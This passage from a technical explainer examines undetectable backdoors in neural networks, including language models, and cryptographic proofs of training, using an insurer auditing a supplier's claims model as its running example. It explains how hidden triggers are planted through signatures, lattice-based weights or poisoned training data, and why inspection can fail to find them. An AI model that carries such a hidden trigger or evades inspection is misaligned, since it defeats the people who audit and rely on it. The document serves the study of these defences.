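- **Full access.** D receives the complete description of the model, with every weight. Again, every efficient D must have a negligible advantage. This is white-box undetectability.
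- **Unlimited computing power.** D can run any test at all on the full description. Its largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between honest and altered models, so this distance must be small. This is statistical undetectability.

The theorem about secret collisions is of the statistical kind. Strictly, it doesn't imply white-box undetectability, because its bound is not negligible.

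If backdoors are undetectable, any efficient inspection that never certifies a backdoored model must also reject almost every honestly trained model. Suppose the inspection certifies an honestly trained model with probability p. It then distinguishes honest models from backdoored ones with advantage p, which must be negligible because the backdoors are undetectable.

### Digital signatures and query access

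In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is a weak assumption, since it follows from the hardness of solving SIS, computing discrete logarithms or finding hash collisions.

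Goldwasser and colleagues show that any model h has a counterpart h̃ that makes the same decisions except on inputs containing a valid signature, where the holder of the secret key chooses the decision. A short reduction proves that queries can't reveal the difference:

1. Suppose an efficient inspector distinguishes h̃ from h by queries, with an advantage that is not negligible.
2. The two models answer every query alike unless it contains a valid signature.
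3. The inspector must therefore have submitted a valid signature with non-negligible probability, without having the secret key.
4. This is a forgery, which the security of the signature scheme rules out.

An inspector with full access to the code of h̃ may recognise the signature check, but still can't efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so a fraudster who has bought a hundred altered claims can't use them to make another.

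Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant that looks more like an ordinary network. It uses a lattice-based signature scheme in which checking a signature means checking linear equations modulo q, which a four-layer network can do. They say they cannot prove that this variant is undetectable to someone who sees the weights.

Training the model a little further may also fail to destroy a hidden mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent, with one extra layer and a few times as many weights, that gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves unchanged. An inspector with full access would probably find such a network suspicious, because it can't learn.

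### Continuous LWE and random Fourier features

The 2022 paper's results against inspectors with full access cover two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training.

A network with random Fourier features computes the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Each gᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and training chooses only the wᵢ. In the altered network, there is a secret vector s for which every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn plus some whole turns, which reverses its sign. For example, a shift of 3.5 turns changes cos(2π · 0.1), which is 0.81, to cos(2π · 3.6), which is −0.81. This reverses the decision unless the total was almost zero.

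To spot the altered vectors, an inspector would have to solve a version of continuous learning with errors (continuous LWE), which replaces the whole numbers modulo q in LWE with real numbers modulo 1. The solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d standard normal numbers. The task is to tell whether z is uniformly random between 0 and 1 or satisfies

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1)

for a secret direction u and small random errors e. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is at least as hard as approximating the hardest instances of standard lattice problems on a quantum computer, provided that γ is at least 2√d and the errors are not too small.

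The altered vectors gᵢ are distributed like those y for which z is close to one half. They fall into narrow bands 1/γ apart along u, but are exactly normally distributed in every perpendicular direction. With d = 100, the bands are at most 0.05 apart, while the standard deviation is 1. Anyone who knows u can see the bands immediately, but measuring only how widely the vectors spread in each direction reveals practically nothing unusual.

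If the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient inspector can detect the change, even one who has all the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in drawing the random numbers.

The theorem still holds when the secret s alters very few of an input's values, but security is weaker. If s alters only 100 of a photograph's 10,000 pixels, the proof relies on lattices in about 100 dimensions, which is too few for the proof to give practical assurance, as with the insurer's 100-row matrix.

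The secret is also less useful than it first seemed. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that changes a model's decision. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than its holder can, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the holder could change decisions with far smaller alterations than naturally occurring adversarial examples need.

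This correction doesn't affect undetectability. Undetectability implies that the outsider's method also works on honest networks. Anyone can check whether the method succeeded, so if it succeeded only on altered networks, it could be used to detect them. Fraudsters would have no reason to pay the supplier, and the insurer would be no safer with an honest network of this kind.

### Sparse PCA and one-layer ReLU networks

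The other result with full access concerns a network that averages the outputs of many random ReLUs and compares the average with a threshold. In the altered version, the random weight vectors spread slightly more widely in one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this direction is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Moving an input along the direction raises the average, so someone who knows it can turn denials into approvals but not the reverse.

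The hardness of this problem follows from the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on n points, each pair is connected with probability one half. Planting a clique means secretly choosing k of these points and connecting every pair among them. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an untouched random graph when k is far below √n. This is a weaker basis for security than lattice problems, because trying all groups of a few times log n points solves the problem in far less than exponential time.

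### Obfuscation and image classifiers

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) uses it to extend white-box undetectability to a much wider class of networks, including language models.

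Bogdanov and colleagues point out that known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. The result also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, since otherwise the obfuscation would reveal which models had been altered. An insurer could refuse to buy a model that contains such a circuit.

Two papers from May 2026 cover more realistic image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. They note that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. A proof for such a model must first define a clean version of it, and the guarantee holds only relative to that definition. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) places the secret in a classifier's internal representation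 of its inputs. Its evidence is experimental and includes tests where the backdoor survived several defences that a user might apply after training.

| Construction | Models covered | Inspector | Assumption for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any model | Efficient, with queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Continuous LWE (2022) | One hidden layer of random cosines | Efficient, with all weights | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
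| Sparse PCA (2022) | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Efficient, with all weights | Planted clique conjecture |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Networks and language models with obfuscated circuits | Efficient, with all weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
| Sparse PCA (2026) | Pre-trained image classifiers | Efficient, with all weights | Sparse PCA is hard, given a definition of a clean model |
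| Secret collisions (2026) | Networks with a random compressing first layer | Any | None |

### Whether inspection can certify a model

The argument that the insurer can't certify its model by inspection has three premises:

1. The hardness assumption holds.
2. One of the constructions covers the kind of model that the insurer bought.
3. The inspector is efficient and sees only the finished model.

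If all three are true, the conclusion follows, since any certificate that is never wrong would also reject almost all honest models.

The hardness assumption could be false. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems would remove the basis for the continuous LWE result, but it would also break any lattice commitments an insurer relies on. A better objection is that a particular network may be too small for the theorems to offer the supplier much protection, as in the example with 100 pixels.

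The second premise is the weakest, because none of these proofs covers a large model trained in the ordinary way. The 2022 proofs for full access require a layer that stays random, but ordinary training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training. The theorems rule out a method that certifies networks of every kind, but a method for a particular architecture and training procedure might still exist.

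However, the lack of an impossibility proof is not evidence that inspection works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which an attacker alters the last layer of a trained face-recognition network so that a chosen person no longer matches their own photographs. Overall accuracy hardly changes, and the attacker can evade tests based on the rank or singular values of the weights. Nobody has proved that this tampering is undetectable, but the insurer would need to know what to look for. It is therefore an open question whether inspection can certify that a large language model has no backdoor.

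The insurer can make the third premise false by looking at more than the finished model. In the continuous LWE and sparse PCA constructions from 2022, the supplier cheats only in choosing random numbers. The insurer could supply those numbers and demand a proof of training that shows the supplier used them. It could also watch for altered inputs once the model is in use. The continuous LWE secret is the same vector for every input, so anyone who has the original and altered versions of a claim can subtract one from the other to find it. Subtraction wouldn't work against the signature construction, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

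### Immunisation by averaging

The insurer can also give up on detection and use the model in a way that disables a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose an immunisation method for models that output a score between −1 and 1. In place of h(x), the insurer uses h̄(x), the average of h(x + t) over random vectors t whose entries are normal with standard deviation σ. For inputs with d numbers, they prove that

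|h̄(x) − h̄(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − y‖
error(h̄) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

where the error is the average distance from the correct score. The first bound holds for every h, however malicious. The second needs two conditions, that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region.

The conditions are hard to meet. If photographs have 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 255, and the insurer wants a change of 1 in a single pixel to move the score by at most 0.25, then σ must be about 15.4 and the possible loss of accuracy is about 3,080 · L. To keep this loss below 0.1, L must be so small that even the correct scores of an all-black and an all-white photograph differ by at most 0.83. Protection against a secret vector of length 20 would lower that limit to 0.04, and the correct scores would then vary so little that the task would hardly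 need a model.

Averaging may work better in practice than the bound suggests, and the insurer can measure the accuracy of h̄ on its own data. The method also takes more computation. Estimating the average to within 0.1, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, takes about 2,900 runs of the model for each decision.

The insurer has to choose σ without knowing how large the supplier's alterations are, and a supplier that knows σ can use larger ones. Averaging also fails if the model is wrong throughout a neighbourhood, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. For example, a supplier that wants one customer's claim denied can build a model that denies that claim and every claim close to it, so that the average is still a denial, with no noticeable effect on overall accuracy.

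### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at random inputs from the whole population instead of inputs near the one in question. Their definition of security requires the results to be practically the same for every sufficiently accurate model the supplier might deliver, so the insurer doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

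The method requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the insurer can check with a fresh sample. It also requires the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, an assumption about the world that the supplier cannot influence.

Suppose the correct repair cost is a linear function of a single feature, 3 + 2x, and the model is right almost everywhere but gives 40 at x = 5. The insurer can find the correct cost at x = 5 without using the model's answer there. It queries the model at x = 1 and x = 2, gets 5 and 7, and extends the line through those points to x = 5, which gives 13.

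With several features, the procedure picks two random points on a line through the input. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like a random claim, so the model is probably right at both. The procedure repeats this several times and takes the median of the results, in case the model is wrong at some of the points. The theorem assumes that claims are spread uniformly over a convex region (one without dents or holes).

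The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features n, and the insurer needs no labelled claims beyond those for the accuracy check. But extending the lines magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 30 features, guaranteeing a repair cost within $600 of the ideal prediction requires a model that is usually accurate to within $1. An insurer with a few hundred labelled claims could more easily fit a linear function itself, so the method is mainly useful when there are many features and few labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version for polynomials, which magnifies errors much more.

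Another of their methods produces an entire clean model. It works when all features are yes-or-no values, every combination of them is equally likely, and the correct answers are close to a function such as a shallow decision tree. If yes and no are coded as 1 and −1, any such function is a weighted sum of products of features. Every nonzero weight in this sum must be at least a certain size, say 0.3. If the supplied model's mean squared error is at most 0.0025, none of its weights can be off by more than 0.1. Weights that should be zero are then at most 0.1 in size, and the others are at least 0.2. The insurer can therefore identify the right products whatever the supplier has hidden, and re-estimate their weights from fresh data.

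For trees whose depth is about log n, removing a backdoor takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random labelled examples alone. Removal therefore takes less computation than training a new model, and it is worth doing only when that is true.

Removing a backdoor by querying the model depends on some pattern in the correct answers. If they were completely random, the model's answers to other inputs would reveal nothing about the input in question, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that removal would then need about as much data as training from scratch. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models. The right decision about a photograph of a damaged car is unlikely to be a linear function of its pixels, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree, so an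 insurer that buys an image model can't yet rely on these guarantees.

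## Proofs of how a model was trained

An insurer that can't certify a model by inspecting its weights can ask the supplier to prove how it was trained. A proof of training shows that committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on committed data. Such proofs exist for decision trees, small neural networks and single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. How much they protect the insurer depends on who chose the data and the random numbers.

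### The training relation

The statement consists of three commitments: com_W to the weights W, com_D to the training data D, and com_r to the random numbers r. The supplier's witness contains W, D, r and the strings that open the commitments. The test succeeds if all three openings are correct and

W = Train(D, r)

The random numbers determine, for example, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Train is a public program that fixes the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof therefore doesn't hide the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

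*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of how a model was trained from proofs of its test results and proofs of its individual outputs. An insurer can combine all three by having them refer to the same commitment to the model's weights, com_W.

The relation requires exact equality, so training proofs, like proofs of a network's output, use integers or fixed-point numbers. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) note in *ZKBoost* that floating-point training leaves no unique record to check against.

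### Proving one gradient step

Suppose a model predicts a repair cost as w · x, its weight w is 3, and a training example has x = 2 and a correct cost of 10. One step of gradient descent works as follows:

1. The forward pass gives a prediction of 6, so the error is −4.
2. The backward pass calculates the gradient, the rate at which the squared error changes with w. It is 2 · (−4) · 2 = −16.
3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 · (−16) = 3.8.

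If the prover keeps one decimal place, an update of 0.04 rounds to zero, and repeating it never changes the weight. Training therefore needs more digits than running a finished model does.

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If G is the gradient for the layer's outputs, the backward pass computes XᵀG to update the weights and GWᵀ to pass to the previous layer. A training step needs about three matrix products where inference needs one, and the prover can use sumcheck for all of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives two more reasons why proofs of training are larger. Many training methods keep running averages for every weight, which the prover must update and carry from step to step. The prover must also show that it sampled the right examples from the committed data.

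### Linking thousands of steps

The supplier commits to the weights after every training step. The proof for step t shows that the supplier knows the weights committed to in com_(t−1) and com_t, and that one correct training step turns the first set into the second. Each intermediate commitment appears in two proofs, and because the commitments are binding, the supplier must use the same weights in both.

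A run of 100,000 steps produces 100,000 proofs, and the verifier has to check them all. Recursive composition avoids this by having the proof for step t also show that the prover has checked a valid proof that all the earlier steps led to com_(t−1). The verifier then checks only the last proof, however long the run was.

Recursion weakens the theoretical guarantee in two ways. The circuit must contain the hash function that generates the challenges, a case the random oracle model doesn't cover. The extractor must also work backwards through the chain, recovering each earlier proof from the next. If each level doubled the extractor's running time, 100,000 levels would multiply it by 2^100,000, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Combining the proofs in pairs, and repeating this with the results until one proof remains, takes only 17 levels and would multiply the running time by about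 131,000. Designers of long chains usually assume that extraction still works, and no known attack exploits this gap in the theory.

### Proofs for small models and decision trees

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published one of the first practical systems for proving how a model was trained, which covered logistic regression. Kaizen followed in 2024 for neural networks. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kaizen proves each gradient step with a GKR-based protocol and combines the proofs recursively. Kaizen's soundness depends on a binding polynomial commitment and on the hash function that supplies the challenges. *zkLLMPoT* gives Kaizen's proving time as about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

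An insurer may not need a neural network, because many companies use XGBoost for tables of data. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Melissaris and colleagues prove a complete run without repeating it. Their prover starts from the finished trees:

1. It shows which leaf of each tree every training record reaches.
2. It adds up the records' statistics from the leaves to the root.
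3. It shows that every split was the best one available and that every leaf has the right value.

Once the prover has fixed the scores that pass from one tree to the next, it can check the trees in parallel.

For 100 trees, this took 19 minutes on the smallest of three datasets and 53 minutes on the largest, which has tens of thousands of records. The prover and verifier each used one processor thread on an ordinary cloud server with a fast connection. On a slower connection, the times rose to between 32 and 93 minutes. The accuracy of the fixed-point version of XGBoost was within one percentage point of the usual version's.

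The proof relies on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE). For each private number x, the verifier holds two secret numbers K and Δ, and the prover holds the tag M = K + xΔ. If K = 7, Δ = 5 and x = 3, the tag is 22. To change x to 4, the prover would need the tag 27, which it can't calculate without knowing Δ. Fast methods for setting up these numbers assume that learning parity with noise is hard. This problem is a relative of LWE in which most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.

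The tags convince only the verifier who holds Δ, so the auditor can't pass the proof on to customers. The two parties also exchange between 52 and 154 gigabytes, which is practical for a single audit of a claims model.

Melissaris and colleagues also found that earlier proofs of this kind didn't fully prevent numbers from wrapping around the modulus, so a prover could reverse a comparison between two splits and pass off the worse one as the best. Their protocol prevents this.

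VeriDP (Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that training followed the rules of differential privacy. In each step, the trainer caps the length of every example's gradient and then adds random noise. With a cap of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Reported proving times range from 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds, one pass through 50,000 examples would take about five days. Memory is the main obstacle to using VeriDP on larger models.

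### Proofs of fine-tuning

The largest models in this field appear in proofs of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, for example, LoRA can train one matrix with 8 columns and another with 8 rows, and add their product to the original. The trainer then updates 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse that commitment at every training step.

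Liao and colleagues prove that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update were computed correctly for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, uses elliptic-curve commitments that are binding if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and relies on the random oracle model for its challenges.

| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time | Hardware |
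|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKBoost | A complete XGBoost run | 100 trees | 19–53 min | One thread on a cloud server |
| Kaizen | Gradient steps, combined recursively | VGG-11 | About 15 min per step | – |
| VeriDP | Private gradient steps | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34–8.5 s per example | One CPU core |
| zkLoRA (VeriLoRA) | LoRA steps, proved separately | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments | One 80 GB A100 GPU |
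| Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs | LoRA steps, folded into one certificate | – | 16.8–31.2 s per step | Two to four 80 GB GPUs |

The zkLoRA times are for training steps on a single example. If an insurer fine-tuned the slowest 13-billion-parameter model on 10,000 claims, one per step, proving the run would take about 93 days on one GPU. Because the system doesn't combine its proofs, checking them would take another ten hours.

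*zkLLMPoT* avoids this computation by leaving the training run out of the proof. Despite its name, it proves only how well a committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. It reports 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, and the time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The auditor can also compare the model with an earlier committed version to confirm that it has improved. But a stolen or backdoored model could also pass.

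### The gap to current models

The largest neural network in the table for which a system proves updates to all the weights has 11.2 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, about 60,000 times as many.

The amount of training data is another obstacle. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, a step with 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds to prove, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At that speed, one GPU would need about 3,900 years to prove training on a trillion tokens. The prover can prove steps in parallel once the run has finished, so a thousand GPUs could do it in about four years. These estimates cover only LoRA updates, whereas ordinary training changes every weight.

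Committing to every step but proving only a random sample takes less computation. VeriML, an early system for simple models, works this way. If a supplier cheats in 1% of 100,000 steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 of them will almost certainly notice. But a supplier can replace the honest weights with backdoored ones in a single false step, which the same sample would catch only 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching suppliers that skip work to save money.

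Keeping the necessary records is already feasible. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns sampled parts of the computation on trusted hardware. It slows training by 11–36% and stores 179–304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. They regard replacing the trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs as an open problem.

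### A jointly chosen seed

The training relation does not restrict how r is chosen. If r is a list of all the random numbers, the supplier can choose any list. It can pick a first layer with a secret collision, train the rest of the network honestly and still give a valid proof. zkLoRA likewise takes its random starting matrices as given.

The auditor can instead require the supplier to generate every random number from a short seed with a specified cryptographic hash function. The supplier can no longer choose the numbers freely, but it can try many seeds. After a million attempts, it can expect to find starting weights with a one-in-a-million property.

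A coin-tossing protocol, an idea that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981, removes this choice:

1. The supplier commits to the data, the training program and a random string a.
2. The auditor sends a random string b.
3. The seed is a ⊕ b, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. For a = 0110 and b = 1011, it is 1101.
4. The supplier trains the model and proves that it used this seed.

Binding prevents the supplier from changing *a* after seeing *b*, so the seed is random if the auditor is honest. Hiding prevents the auditor from choosing *b* to suit *a*, so the seed is also random if only the supplier is honest. The supplier must fix the data before learning the seed, because it could otherwise adjust the data to suit the seed.

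Choosing the seed jointly would also prevent a supplier from planting a secret collision in a random first layer. The supplier could not control the resulting matrix, so the hardness assumption that keeps outsiders from finding a planted collision would also keep the supplier from finding one. This is an inference from the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, not a claim made in the papers on the training-proof systems described here.

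The argument has two weak points. First, the usual guarantee for random number generators assumes that the attacker doesn't know the seed. The supplier does know it, so the analysis has to treat the hash function as a random oracle. Second, collisions are hard to find only if the layer is large enough, and the theorems give no practical assurance for the 100-row layer in the earlier example.

Training never changes the first layer of this kind of network, so if the supplier reveals the seed, an insurer that has the weights can regenerate that layer's matrix and compare it with the one it received. This check avoids a computationally demanding proof of the whole run, but it doesn't cover the other layers. If training changes every layer, the starting weights are no longer visible in the finished model, and only a proof of the full run can connect them to the seed.

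### Bad data and unreported runs

A supplier can also plant a backdoor through the training data. Suppose it adds a few thousand invented claims whose repair costs all end in 37 and labels them all "approve". An honest training run may then teach the model to approve any claim with that ending. The proof would still be valid, and a test on fresh claims would probably miss the backdoor.

The insurer can ask for further proofs about the data. Melissaris and colleagues suggest proving that the data came from approved sources, or that it excludes certain copyrighted works. But a program that looks for exact copies of a book would miss a paraphrase. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that software that fetches data from the web can guarantee that the data came from a particular site, but not that the site's information is correct.

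A proof can't show that the committed data are representative, because that depends on information outside the dataset. It also can't show that the supplier obtained the data lawfully. For example, a hospital's digital signature on a set of records shows that the hospital released them, but not that the patients agreed.

With a chatbot, the problem extends to the training target, which is often a high score from a second network called a reward model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a committed reward model produced a given score, but explicitly doesn't claim that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. Fine-tuning proofs also take the original model as given, so a backdoor already in it may survive correct fine-tuning.

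Finally, a supplier can train many models and prove how it trained only the one it likes. Each model gives it another chance to pass by luck, as each repeated audit does. Jointly chosen seeds help because the supplier can prove a run only if it asked the auditor for a seed beforehand, and the auditor can count the requests. But the supplier can still experiment privately with its own seeds, find data that produce the behaviour it wants under almost any seed, and then ask the auditor for one.
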